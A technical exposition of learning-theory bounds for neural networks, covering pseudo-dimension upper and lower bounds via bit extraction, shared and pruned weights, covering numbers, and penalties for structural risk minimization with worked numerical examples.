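In a general ReLU network, layer i contributes mkᵢ net inputs. Each is a polynomial of degree at most i in Wᵢ variables, since a ReLU does not raise the degree and the next layer multiplies its output by one more weight. The number of patterns is therefore at most

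$$\prod_{i=1}^{L} 2\Big(\frac{2em\,i\,k_i}{W_i}\Big)^{W_i} \le 2^L\Big(\frac{2emR}{\sum_i W_i}\Big)^{\sum_i W_i}.$$

The inequality is again the weighted AM-GM inequality. As with one hidden layer, we obtain the theorem by solving for the largest m for which 2ᵐ could be at most this bound.

Depth affects this product through the degree i of the polynomials and the exponent ΣWᵢ. The degree is inside the parentheses, so it ends up inside the logarithm and has little effect on the final bound. The exponent equals L̄W and produces the factor L̄ in that bound. In the example, the exponent is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12, twice the number of weights, because a₁ and b₁ were variables in all three rounds and a₂ and b₂ in two.

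If the two hidden units were threshold units, each round would involve only its own weights. Once we know whether the first unit outputs 0 or 1 at a data point, the net input of the second unit is either a₂ + b₂ or b₂, neither of which depends on a₁ or b₁. Each of the three rounds then has two variables and degree 1, so the product is 8(em)⁶ and the pseudo-dimension is at most 44. For threshold networks of any depth, the exponent is W. The theorem bounds their pseudo-dimension by L + W log₂(4eU log₂(2eU)), where L appears only as an added term and is never larger than W.

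The layer-by-layer bound, of order WL log W, is usually smaller than the bound of order WU, because L log W is usually smaller than the number of units U. In very narrow, deep networks, the layer-by-layer bound is larger. If the width is fixed and the depth L grows, W and U are both proportional to L, so WU is of order L² and WL log W is of order L² log L.

### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

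To show that the depth factor is necessary, one must construct networks that shatter about WL log W points. Earlier constructions reached W log W (Maass) and WL (Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir). The second uses bit extraction, in which some first-layer weights store the labels as binary digits and later layers read out the digits.

Suppose we want to label the twelve cells of a table with three rows and four columns. The input specifies a row and a column, with one input coordinate for each row and one for each column. The coordinates for the chosen row and column are 1 and the others are 0. We store each row of labels as one weight:

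| Row | Labels | Weight in binary | Weight in decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.1011 | 0.6875 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.0110 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.1100 | 0.75 |

The first layer multiplies each weight by the input coordinate for its row and adds the results. Two of the three products are zero, so the sum is the weight for the chosen row, which is 0.6875 for row 1. The next layers test whether this number is at least 1/2. Because it is, the first binary digit is 1. Doubling the number and subtracting this digit leaves 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary and contains the remaining three digits. Since 0.375 is less than 1/2, the second digit is 0, and doubling gives 0.75. Two more rounds show that the third and fourth digits are both 1. The last two layers use the column coordinates to select the requested digit.

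Any other labeling of the table can be produced by changing only the three stored weights, so the network shatters all twelve points. With n stored weights of m digits each, it shatters nm points. The stored numbers take finitely many values, so a steep ramp built from ReLUs can replace the jump and carry out the test against 1/2 exactly.

Reading one digit takes a fixed number of layers, so L layers can read about L digits from each weight, which gives the lower bound of order WL. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues improved this bound by reading r digits at once. The first r digits of a number between 0 and 1 depend only on which of 2ʳ equal intervals contains it. A block of five layers can test all these intervals in parallel and pass on the r digits together with the remainder. Reading more digits per block needs fewer layers but more weights, since the number of intervals doubles with each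 extra digit.

The formulas in their theorem give the following sizes for networks that store 1,000 numbers of 20 digits each.

| Digits read at once | Layers | Weights and biases | Points shattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 1,642 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 53 | 1,662 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 28 | 2,332 | 20,000 |

Reading two digits at once halves the depth and needs only 20 more weights. For general W and L, the construction reads r = ½ log₂(W/L) digits at once. Each stored number can then have about (L/16) log₂(W/L) digits, and almost all of the W weights are available for storage. The network therefore shatters about (1/16)·WL log₂(W/L) points when W is much larger than L.

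Almost all the weights in this construction are in the first layer, where they contribute most to the effective depth. A weight near the input can store many labels because many later layers can decode them, while a weight leading into the output unit has none after it. This supports the way the upper bound counts weights, but the lower bound does not show that the pseudo-dimension reaches L̄W log W for every arrangement of weights.

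The construction also explains why depth does not help threshold networks in the same way. A threshold unit can extract the first digit but cannot pass on the remainder. According to Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, the lower bound for ReLU networks also holds for networks that combine threshold units with units that output their net input unchanged.

### How far the lower bound reaches

Bit extraction cannot give a better lower bound for ReLU networks than this one, apart from the constant. To read the last digit of an integer x, a network must compute whether x is odd or even. As x runs from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1, the answer changes 2ᵐ − 1 times. A ReLU network with one input computes a piecewise-linear function, so it needs at least that many pieces, give or take one. Each layer can multiply the number of pieces by at most a constant times the number of weights leading into it, and over L layers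 the product is at most (24W/L)^L. It follows that

$$m \le L\log_2(26W/L).$$

A ReLU network with 661 weights and three layers cannot compute the last digit of every 38-bit integer. Since at most W weights can store digits, the technique of storing digits in weights shatters at most on the order of WL log(W/L) points.

For ReLU networks, the bounds leave little room for improvement. The upper bound has a factor of log W where the lower bound has log(W/L), and these factors are of the same order as long as L is below, say, W^0.99. When L is proportional to W, the upper bound of order W² matches the order of the lower bound. Between these two ranges, the upper and lower bounds can differ by at most a logarithmic factor in order.

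A simple argument shows what the lower bound implies for penalties. Suppose a network shatters V points and can output exactly 0 or 1 at each of them. Suppose also that the data are drawn uniformly from these points, with any fixed labeling. A sample of n examples misses at least V − n of the points. Because the class contains every labeling, it contains a function that is right at every sampled point and wrong at all the others. This function has zero training error and a risk of at least 1 − n/V.

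The 1,642-weight network in the table shatters 20,000 points, so with 10,000 examples, about six times the number of weights, the gap between risk and training error can be at least 1/2. A penalty that covers this gap for every distribution must therefore be at least 1/2. More generally, if a distribution-free penalty depends on the architecture only through W and L, it cannot become small until n exceeds order WL log(W/L), so the factor L cannot be removed for ReLU networks.

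This conclusion assumes that weights are exact real numbers. The 20-digit construction needs stored weights with 20 binary digits and other weights of about 2²² (four million) to make the ramps steep enough. A computer stores each weight with a fixed number of bits b, so W weights can take at most 2^(bW) combinations of values. A class with that many functions can shatter at most bW points, whatever the network's depth. Zhang, whose networks also store long binary strings in single numbers, uses the same count to show how much finite precision reduces accuracy.

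For 32-bit weights, this bound is 32W. The layer-by-layer theorem gives about 55W for the first of the two 1,961-weight networks above and about 32.4W for the second, so counting bits gives the smaller bound for both. Counting bits also gives networks with the same W the same penalty, however their weights are arranged. Depth therefore affects the bound for networks with exact weights, but for networks stored with b bits per weight, it affects the smaller of the two bounds only when L̄ times the logarithm is below b.

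The special inputs of the construction, however, are not essential. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) studies networks that can fit any labels on any N points in the unit ball that are pairwise at least δ apart. The first part of the network projects the points onto a line so that the integer parts of their positions are all different. The second part attaches two long integers to each point, one containing the positions of a block of points and the other containing their labels. The third part decodes both integers, finds the entry that matches the point's position, and outputs the corresponding label.

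Networks of constant width can do this with on the order of √(N log N) parameters if the input dimension is fixed and both 1/δ and the number of different labels grow at most polynomially in N. Such networks can thus fit a number of points almost quadratic in W, which is close to the upper bound because L is proportional to W at constant width.

Points that may be extremely close together are harder to fit. Yang and Yang cite a 1997 result by Sontag that a network needs order N parameters to shatter every set of N points. The pseudo-dimension requires the network to shatter only one set of N points.

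### Activations of higher degree

Powers of the ReLU, max(0, x)ᵏ, are common where a network has to be smooth, for example in solving differential equations. The proof above still works for them, but the degree of the polynomials grows faster. With the squared ReLU, a unit squares its net input, and the next layer multiplies the result by another weight. In the narrow six-weight network, the degrees in the three rounds are therefore 1, 3 and 7 instead of 1, 2 and 3. The degree grows exponentially with the number of layers L, so its logarithm is proportional to L. Each weight then contributes a term of order L in up to L rounds, which gives the term WL².

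| Activation | Lower bound for the largest value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | W log W | W log W |
| Piecewise linear | WL log(W/L) | WL log W, and WU |
| Piecewise polynomial, degree 2 or more | WL log(W/L) | WL log W + WL², and WU |

For degree 2 or more, the bounds can differ by a factor of up to about L/log W. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues write that closing this gap will require a technique other than bit extraction. Their theorem on reading the last digit supports this only for piecewise-linear activations. For at most q pieces of degree at most D, it says

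$$m \le L\log_2(13qW/L) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(L+1)\log_2 D.$$

When D is at least 2, the second term allows on the order of L² digits. The theorem therefore does not rule out a bit-extraction network that matches the upper bound WL², although nobody has constructed one.

Recent papers still use bounds from both ends of this range. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* lists a bound of order WL log W + WL² for piecewise-polynomial activations, and *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) relies on the 2019 theorem for ReLUs. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the older bounds, of order W² and L²W log W, for powers of the ReLU.

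When a network is trained to solve a differential equation, the training error measures how well its derivatives satisfy the equation, so they need bounds too. For ReLU networks, *Nearly Optimal VC-Dimension and Pseudo-Dimension Bounds for Deep Neural Network Derivatives* shows that first derivatives have a pseudo-dimension of at most order N²L² log L log N, where N is the width and L the number of hidden layers. A fully connected network of this shape has about N²L weights, so the order is the same as for the network itself up to a logarithmic factor. The orders are similar because, in each region of weight space where every unit's on/off state at the data points is fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights, and so is its derivative with respect to an input. For the squared ReLU, Tepakbong, Fan and colleagues, in *$H^2(\Omega)$ A Priori Error Bounds*, take the bound for the network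 from the 2019 paper and prove new ones for its higher derivatives.

### Shared, tied and missing weights

In the proof, W is the number of variables, so connections that share a weight add one variable in total, and a connection with a fixed weight adds none. The number of units still matters, because each unit adds m polynomials whose signs we have to count.

Zhou and Huo (2022), in *Learning Ability of Interpolating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, work this out for sharing within a layer. A convolutional network slides one short list of numbers, the filter, along its input, so the same few numbers fill a large weight matrix and most of the other entries are zero. If hidden layer j has Kⱼ free numbers and there are J hidden layers, their bound for ReLUs has the familiar form, with

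$$d_J + \sum_{j=1}^{J}(J - j + 2)K_j$$

in place of L̄W, where d_J is the width of the last hidden layer. Since L = J + 1, a free number in the first layer counts L times, as before.

Consider a network of this kind with 100 inputs, ten hidden layers and filters with five entries. Each layer is four units wider than the one before. The hidden layers' weight matrices have 145,280 entries, but the network has only 394 free parameters, including the biases and the output weights. The expression above is about 1,190. Counting every matrix entry as a free weight would make the bound several hundred times too large.

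Weights can also be tied across layers, as in the networks of Zhang, where a fixed linear map, with constants added, turns a few free numbers into all the weights. Sharing is a special case, and so is training in a fixed subspace, where the weights may move only in a few directions chosen in advance. The relevant count is the rank r of the linear map, which is the number of directions in which the weights can really move. Zhang proves that

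$$\mathrm{Pdim} \le 8rU.$$

In this bound U includes every unit of the deployed network, even though most of its weights may be fixed.

Bit extraction shows that the bound must depend on the number of units, U. In the construction above, only the stored numbers depend on the labels, and the rest of the network is a fixed decoder. If it stores a single number of m digits and reads them one at a time, the network has one free weight and 13m + 2 units, and it shatters m points. Its pseudo-dimension can therefore grow in proportion to U. With r stored numbers, the network shatters rm points, so Zhang's bound has the right order in both r and U.

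For wide networks the layer-by-layer argument gives a smaller bound. If we write every weight in terms of the r free numbers, the net inputs in layer i are polynomials of degree at most i in r variables. The exponent is then at most rL, and the pseudo-dimension is at most of order rL log R. However, tied weights do not always produce a factor L. In *Learnability of Competitive Threshold Models*, a neural network simulates the spread of competing influences through a social network by repeating the same computation at each step of the process. The textbook bound grows with the number of steps, but the paper shows by induction over the steps that the VC-dimension does not, apart from logarithmic factors.

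These bounds depend on how the free numbers determine the weights. If the map from free numbers to weights could be arbitrary, a single free number could reach every setting of the weights, and the class would be as rich as if every weight were free. Zhang notes that even a continuous map can do this, by following a space-filling curve. Low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune large models, writes each change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, so Zhang's theorem does not cover it. The weights are still polynomials of degree 2 in the free numbers, however, so the sign-pattern lemma applies with degrees about twice as large. This changes the bound only slightly because the degrees appear only inside the logarithm.

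Zero weights do not increase the bound if the architecture fixes their positions, because the theorem of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues holds for any pattern of connections without cycles, and W counts only connections that exist. Pruning chooses the positions after looking at the data, so the class must contain every network with at most s nonzero weights among P possible ones. Its growth function is at most the sum of the growth functions for all choices of positions. There are at most (eP/s)ˢ ways to choose s positions, which adds s log₂(eP/s) to the bound on the logarithm of the number of patterns. If pruning leaves 1,000 of 100,000 weights, this adds about 8 per remaining weight, less than the typical contribution of L̄ times the logarithm. The right count for a pruned network is therefore close to the number of remaining weights, with a moderate addition for the choice of positions.

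Counting every possible connection gives a valid bound but can weaken a result considerably. Ni and colleagues study Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which put an adjustable function of one variable on each connection instead of a fixed activation in each unit. They rewrite such a network with P parameters as an ordinary network whose activation is a power of the ReLU, and they count all its weights, including zeros. That count can be as large as a constant times P². Squaring the count halves the exponent of 1/ε in their lower bound on the number of parameters needed to approximate every function of a given smoothness to within ε. The bounds they start from allow missing connections, so they could count only the connections in use when the zeros are in the same positions for every function in the class.

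## Turning a pseudo-dimension bound into a penalty

A pseudo-dimension bound is often a number in the thousands, while a penalty has to be on the same scale as the training error, between 0 and 1. The conversion first replaces the infinite class with a finite list of functions that approximates it on the sample. It then moves from the functions to their losses and bounds the largest gap between risk and training error, which gives a penalty for one class. Because the rule compares many classes, the penalty needs another term to account for the search among them.

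### From the dimension to a finite list

Two functions that nearly agree on the sample have nearly the same training error, so we can treat them as one. A set of functions covers a class F at distance ε if every function in F is within ε of some member of the set at every sample point. The covering number is the size of the smallest such set. If F has pseudo-dimension V and its outputs lie between 0 and B, then on any n ≥ V points

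$$\text{covering number} \le \Big(\frac{enB}{\varepsilon V}\Big)^{V}.$$

Anthony and Bartlett, who credit this bound to Haussler and Long (1995), prove it by rounding. Round every output down to a multiple of ε. Rounding is a non-decreasing function, so it cannot raise the pseudo-dimension. The rounded functions take at most N = 1 + ⌊B/ε⌋ values at each point, and a generalization of the growth-function bound shows that on n points there are at most

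$$\sum_{i=0}^{V}\binom{n}{i}(N-1)^i$$

different ones. Functions that round to the same values on the sample are within ε of each other, so one function from each group is enough for a cover.

For example, with V = 10, outputs in [0, 1], 1,000 sample points and ε = 0.1, each point has 11 possible rounded values. That gives about 10¹⁰⁴¹ conceivable patterns, but about 2 × 10³⁴ functions are enough to cover the class.

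The list can be even smaller if functions only need to be close on average over the sample, instead of at every point. Haussler proved in 1995 that e(V + 1)(2e/ε)^V functions are enough when B = 1. This number is about 7 × 10¹⁸ in the example and does not depend on n.

### From functions to losses

The penalty concerns losses, so we need a cover for the losses too. With squared loss, and with predictions and targets in [0, 1],

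$$\big|(f(x)-y)^2-(g(x)-y)^2\big| = |f(x)-g(x)|\cdot|f(x)+g(x)-2y| \le 2\,|f(x)-g(x)|.$$

A cover of the functions at distance ε/2 therefore gives a cover of their losses at distance ε. The same argument works for any other loss that is bounded and has a bounded slope in the prediction. The logarithmic loss has neither property unless we keep the predicted probabilities away from zero.

The outputs have to be bounded because a sample can miss a rare example with a very large loss. Suppose the target is 1,000 with probability 1/100,000 and 0 otherwise. About 90% of samples of 10,000 examples contain no target of 1,000. On those samples, the constant prediction 0 has zero training error, but its risk under squared loss is 10. A penalty computed from the pseudo-dimension alone could not account for this gap, since the class may contain only this one function. Pollard's theorem, which *Sample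 complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (2025) uses, therefore requires both a finite pseudo-dimension and a bounded range [0, H].

A network with a linear output unit has unbounded outputs, and the usual remedy is to clip them. Clipping to [0, 1] does not raise the pseudo-dimension, and if the targets are in [0, 1], it does not raise the loss on any example. If predictions and targets can differ by up to B, the squared loss ranges up to B², and the same absolute accuracy requires about B⁴ times as many examples as when B = 1.

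### From a finite list to a uniform gap

For a single function chosen before we see the data, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the risk and training error differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For a finite list of such functions, the probability that at least one has such a gap is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, by the union bound. A cover alone does not extend this argument to an infinite class, because the cover depends on the sample points and the risk depends on points outside the sample.

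The proof in Anthony and Bartlett gets around this with an imaginary second sample of n examples. If some function's training error is more than ε away from its risk, then with probability at least 1/2 its average loss on the second sample is within ε/2 of the risk, provided n ≥ 4/ε². Its average losses on the two samples then differ by more than ε/2, a condition that doesn't involve the risk and depends only on the function's losses at 2n points.

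On these 2n points we replace the class by a finite cover. If any function's two averages differ by more than ε/2, then those of some function in a fine enough cover differ by more than ε/4. Now pair the examples of the two samples and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members. Swapping does not change the distribution of the data, and for one fixed function the coin tosses make a difference above ε/4 unlikely, again by Hoeffding's inequality. Adding up over the cover gives

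$$P\Big[\text{some } f \in F \text{ has } |R(f)-\hat R(f)|>\varepsilon\Big] \le 4\,\mathcal N_1(\varepsilon/16,\,2n)\;e^{-n\varepsilon^2/32},$$

where 𝒩₁ is the average-distance covering number of F on 2n points. With Haussler's bound for 𝒩₁, the right side equals δ when

$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{32}{n}\Big[V\ln\frac{32e}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac{4e(V+1)}{\delta}\Big].$$

Since ε is at least of order 1/√n, the first logarithm is at most of order log n, and the gap is of order √(V log n / n). *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) similarly bounds the expected largest gap for ReLU networks by a multiple of √(V log(Bn)/n), where B is the largest output. A finer argument removes the logarithm. According to *Non-asymptotic estimates of the minimal risk in statistical learning* (2026), the smallest training error comes within ε of the smallest risk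 once n is of order V/ε², where V is now the VC-dimension of the losses.

The constants in these rates are large. For the 661-weight network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the bound on the pseudo-dimension is about 19,000. The formula above then requires about 410 million examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with probability 95%. Much of this number comes from the proof's use of covers, and counting sign patterns directly will reduce it.

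### The price of searching over classes

So far the class was fixed. Suppose instead that we compare 1,000 classifiers on 1,000 test examples, and that they all guess independently, each with a true error of 1/2. Each measured error is usually within 0.03 of 1/2, but the lowest of the thousand will typically be about 0.45. Choosing the lowest therefore gives a misleading estimate, even though each estimate was sound on its own.

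Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi correct for this in a general setting. Let f̂ₖ be the function chosen from class Fₖ, and suppose we have an estimate Eₖ of its risk that is rarely much too low:

$$P\big[R(\hat f_k) > E_k+\varepsilon\big] \le c\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{for every } k \text{ and every } \varepsilon>0.$$

Here c is a constant and m measures how accurate the estimates are. For an average over m held-out examples, c = 1. The estimate can also be the training error plus a uniform gap, and then m is proportional to n. The penalty is

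$$C_k = E_k-\hat R(\hat f_k)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{m}},$$

so the rule minimizes Eₖ + √(ln k / m). The last term is the search term. Without it, each class would contribute c·e^(−2mε²) to the union bound, and with infinitely many classes the sum would diverge. With it, the contribution of class k shrinks by a factor of k², and the sum over all k is finite. In the example with 1,000 classifiers the search term for the last one is 0.083, enough to cover the 0.05 by which the luckiest one looks better than it is.

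The factor 1/k² is one way to divide the failure probability among the classes. We could give class k any share pₖ, as long as the shares sum to at most 1, and its search term would be √(ln(1/pₖ)/(2m)). This is convenient when the candidates form a grid of depths and widths instead of a single sequence. We can give larger shares to architectures that seem promising, but we have to fix the shares before looking at the data. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) proves its selection guarantee with a weighted union bound of this kind. *Concentration inequalities and cut-off phenomena for penalized model selection* (2025) likewise lets the penalty depend on the complexity of the list of models.

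### The oracle inequality

Write f̂ for the function the rule selects, and assume that each f̂ₖ has the smallest training error in its class. Theorem 1 of Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi has two parts. The first is that the penalized sum is very likely to be close to an upper bound on the risk of the selected function:

$$P\big[R(\hat f)>\hat R(\hat f)+C_{\hat k}+\varepsilon\big] \le 2c\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2},$$

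where k̂ is the index of the selected class. The second part is an oracle inequality:

$$\mathbb E\,R(\hat f)-R^* \le \min_k\Big[\mathbb E\,C_k+\inf_{f\in F_k}R(f)-R^*\Big]+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2ce)}{2m}}.$$

On average, then, the rule does nearly as well as if an oracle had told us which class has the best balance of penalty and approximation error. (The paper prints ln(ce) in the last term, but integrating the tail bound, which has 2c in front, gives ln(2ce).)

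The proof is short. For the first part, the selected function is one of the f̂ₖ, so if it violates the inequality, some f̂ₖ does. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty c\,e^{-2m\left(\varepsilon+\sqrt{\ln k/m}\right)^2} \le \sum_{k=1}^\infty \frac{c}{k^2}\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2} < 2c\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first inequality drops the cross term in the square, and the second holds because the sum of 1/k² is π²/6, which is below 2.

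For the second part, split the risk of f̂ into its penalized sum and whatever exceeds that sum. By the tail bound just proved, the excess is at most √(ln(2ce)/(2m)) on average. The penalized sum is the smallest over all classes, so it is no larger than that of any particular class k. Let fₖ* be the function with the smallest risk in Fₖ. Then

$$\hat R(\hat f)+C_{\hat k} \le \hat R(\hat f_k)+C_k \le \hat R(f_k^*)+C_k,$$

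because f̂ₖ has the smallest training error in its class. The function fₖ* does not depend on the data, so its expected training error equals its risk. Taking expectations gives 𝔼Cₖ plus the smallest risk in Fₖ. This holds for every k, and so for the best one.

Nothing in this proof depends on where the estimates Eₖ come from, so the theorem also covers penalties computed from the data. The distribution-free case starts from an inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis for classifiers,

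$$P\Big[\sup_{f\in F_k}\big(R(f)-\hat R(f)\big)>\varepsilon\Big] \le 4\,\Pi_k(2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2},$$

where Πₖ(2n) is the growth function of class k on 2n points. If the class has VC-dimension Vₖ, between 3 and 2n, the growth function is at most (2en/Vₖ)^Vₖ, and so at most (2n)^Vₖ. Hence

$$E_k = \hat R(\hat f_k)+\sqrt{\frac{V_k\ln(2n)+\ln 4}{n}}$$

satisfies the assumption with c = 1 and m = n/2, and the theorem becomes

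$$\mathbb E\,R(\hat f)-R^* \le \min_k\Bigg[\sqrt{\frac{V_k\ln(2n)+\ln 4}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{n}}+\inf_{f\in F_k}R(f)-R^*\Bigg]+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2e)}{n}}.$$

If some class contains the best possible predictor, its approximation error is zero and the excess risk is at most of order √(log n / n), even if we don't know in advance which class that is. Lugosi and Zeger applied this kind of complexity regularization to neural networks in 1996, building on earlier work by Vapnik and by Barron.

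For regression with a bounded loss, the same inequality applies to the classifiers that indicate whether the loss at an example exceeds a level β. The risk is the average over β in [0, 1] of the probability that the loss exceeds β, and the training error is the same average with the sample fraction in place of the probability. The gap between risk and training error is therefore at most the largest gap at any single β, so we can replace V by the VC-dimension of these classifiers.

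For ReLU networks, this barely changes the bound. With squared loss, clipped outputs and b = √β, whether the loss at an example (x, y) exceeds β depends on the signs of the four polynomials f(x) − y − b, f(x) − y + b, 1 − y − b and y − b. The last round of the layer-by-layer count therefore has four polynomials per example instead of one, and one extra variable, b. For the 661-weight network, the bound on the dimension rises from about 19,000 to about 19,400.

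### One hidden layer, then several

Anthony and Bartlett prove a closely related theorem for classifiers with one hidden layer, a bounded piecewise-linear activation and a threshold unit at the output. Let H_W be the class of such networks with W parameters. The learner chooses W and a function f in H_W together, to minimize

$$\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{c}{n}\Big(W\ln(Wn)+\ln\frac{W}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

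With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the chosen function is at most

$$\inf_W\Bigg[\inf_{f\in H_W}R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{c_1}{n}\Big(W\ln(Wn)+\ln\frac{W}{\delta}\Big)}\Bigg].$$

The search term is inside the square root this time. For a fixed W, the bound would contain ln(1/δ). To let W vary, the proof groups the sizes as 1, 2 to 3, 4 to 7 and so on, and gives each group half the failure probability of the one before. The group containing W then gets at least δ/(2W), which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(W/δ) up to constants. This is tiny compared with W ln(Wn). With 481 parameters, 100 million examples and δ = 0.05, the two terms are about 9 and 11,800.

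The theorem only guarantees that suitable constants c and c₁ exist, so it gives the form of the penalty but not the numerical value needed for model selection. Unlike the expected-risk bound of Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, it bounds the risk with high probability, and its penalty contains the chosen δ.

To extend the penalty to several hidden layers, we insert the bound of order WL log W for V:

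$$\text{penalty of order}\quad\sqrt{\frac{WL\,\log W\,\log n}{n}}.$$

One of these logarithms is unnecessary. It appears because we first used the sign-pattern count to bound the dimension and then used the dimension to bound the growth function, which the sign-pattern count already bounds directly. As before, let R be the sum of i·kᵢ over the layers, where kᵢ is the number of units in layer i, and write S = L̄W for the sum of the cumulative weight counts. On 2n points the growth function is at most 2^L(4enR/S)^S, which gives the penalty

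$$\sqrt{\frac{S\ln(4enR/S)+(L+2)\ln 2}{n}}.$$

This is at most of order √(WL log(Wn)/n), the same as for one hidden layer except for the factor L. For squared loss, S + 1 replaces S and R + 3L replaces R. Anthony and Bartlett interpret the logarithm of the growth function as the number of bits needed to describe a function's behavior on the training data, which relates the rule to the minimum description length principle.

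The covering-number bound required about 410 million examples to guarantee, with probability 95%, a gap of at most 0.1 in squared loss for the 661-weight network. For the same network and guarantee, inserting the dimension of the loss classifiers into the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality reduces this to about 35 million, and using the growth function directly reduces it to about 2.1 million.

The next table shows the effect of doubling the width or the depth. All the networks are fully connected, with 10 inputs and one output, and the sample has 100 million examples. The penalties are for classification and leave out the search term.

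| Hidden layers | W | Bound on V | Penalty from V | Penalty from the growth function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 241 | 4,930 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 40 | 481 | 10,874 | 0.046 | 0.013 |
| 20, 20 | 661 | 19,006 | 0.060 | 0.016 |
| 40, 40 | 2,121 | 63,193 | 0.110 | 0.028 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1,501 | 70,881 | 0.116 | 0.029 |

With one hidden layer, doubling the width doubles the number of weights and multiplies the penalty by about √2. With two or more, most of the weights connect one hidden layer to the next, so doubling the width nearly quadruples W and nearly doubles the penalty. Doubling the depth of a fairly deep network also nearly doubles the penalty, because W and L both double and the penalty depends on their product. If we doubled the depth but narrowed the layers to keep W the same, the penalty would grow by a factor of about √2. Four times as many examples roughly halve the penalty,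 so if we double both width and depth, we need about sixteen times the data to keep the penalty the same.

All these penalties shrink like 1/√n. The rate improves to roughly 1/n when some network in the list has zero risk. Anthony and Bartlett give a version with a penalty of order (W log n + log(W/δ))/n, but its bound multiplies the smallest risk by a constant factor. The corresponding search term in Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi is 2 ln k / m. Regression with squared loss often allows this faster rate even when the targets are noisy.

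### Two forms of the rule

Structural risk minimization chooses the class with the smallest sum of training error and penalty. People often describe it instead as choosing the smallest network whose training error is within some tolerance of every larger network's. Whether the two rules are equivalent depends on the tolerance.

Let k be a class, j any larger class, and suppose the penalties increase with size. If "within tolerance" means

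$$\hat R(\hat f_k) \le \hat R(\hat f_j)+C_j-C_k \quad\text{for every larger } j,$$

then the rules are identical. The condition just requires that the penalized sum of k be no larger than that of any larger class. The class with the smallest sum meets it, and every smaller class fails it when compared with that one (if there is a tie, both rules take the smallest class).

If the tolerance is the whole penalty Cⱼ of the larger class, the condition is easier to meet, and the rule sometimes stops earlier. Suppose a small network has training error 0.20 and penalty 0.05, and a larger one has training error 0.10 and penalty 0.12. The sums are 0.25 and 0.22, so minimizing the sum selects the larger network. But the rule with tolerance Cⱼ keeps the small one, because 0.20 is less than 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22.

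The second rule weakens the guarantee only slightly. If it stops at k while class j has the smallest sum, then R̂(f̂ₖ) ≤ R̂(f̂ⱼ) + Cⱼ, and adding Cₖ to both sides shows that the sum for k exceeds the smallest sum by at most Cₖ. In the example, the difference is 0.03 and Cₖ is 0.05. The second rule makes sense when the memory or running time a larger network needs is a concern. If only the risk matters, minimizing the sum has the better guarantee.

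Under either rule, most large networks do not need to be trained. In the example, the small network has a sum of 0.25, so a network with a penalty above 0.25 cannot be selected even if it fits the data perfectly. Under the second rule, the cutoff is the small network's training error, 0.20.

### When the penalty is too low or too high

If the penalty is too low, the penalized sum may no longer bound the risk. In the coin-toss example, suppose the penalty is 0.01 for the constant predictions and 0.20 for the network with 99 hidden units, which can fit all 100 examples exactly. The best constant has a training error of at most 1/4, but unless the tosses are very unbalanced, its penalized sum is well above 0.20, so the rule picks the network. The network's penalized sum is 0.20, but its risk is at least 0.25. If the penalties are too low by at most η in every class, the bound fails by at most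 η.

A penalty that is too high leaves the upper bound valid and makes the rule favor small classes. If every penalty is a times what it needs to be, with a > 1, the minimum in the oracle inequality satisfies

$$\min_k\,[\,aC_k+A_k\,] \le a\,\min_k\,[\,C_k+A_k\,],$$

where Aₖ is the approximation error. The guarantee therefore gets worse by at most a factor of a. This is little comfort when the penalties are close to 1 already. Even with the growth-function version, the penalty for the 661-weight network in regression exceeds 1 until there are about 13,500 examples. Below that the rule cannot choose this network as long as the list contains a constant predictor, however well the network fits and even if its actual gap is small.

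Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, separates two things one might want from such a theory. One is reliability, which means ending up with a function close to the best available. The other is that "what you see is what you get", meaning that the training error roughly indicates how good the function is. If the penalty is too low, both may fail. If it is too high, the upper bound on the risk remains valid but can be uninformative, and the chosen function may be far from the best. Sterkenburg also warns that these guarantees concern the method before the sample is drawn. It takes a further argument to conclude that a particular network with a low penalized sum probably has a low risk.

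### Mistakes in using the theorems

A common mistake is to use a bound proved for a different activation. The W log W and WL log W bounds are for piecewise-linear activations, so they do not apply to sigmoid or tanh units, or to the GELU, which multiplies its input by a normal probability. With 10 inputs and 20 hidden units, the sigmoid bound is more than 5,000 times the ReLU bound, so the penalty is more than 70 times as large. Using the ReLU bound for a sigmoid network may well give a more sensible choice, since the sigmoid bound is probably very loose, but no theorem supports that choice.

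The search term is also easy to leave out. For networks it is so small next to the rest of the penalty that omitting it rarely changes which class is chosen, but the stated failure probability is then wrong. If each of 20 classes has a 5% chance of breaking its bound, the union bound allows a 100% chance that at least one does. The list of classes must include every class the data could have led us to pick. Trying several activation functions or sets of input features adds classes to the list, but trying several learning rates or random starting points does not, because the uniform bound holds for every function in a class at once, whichever one training finds.

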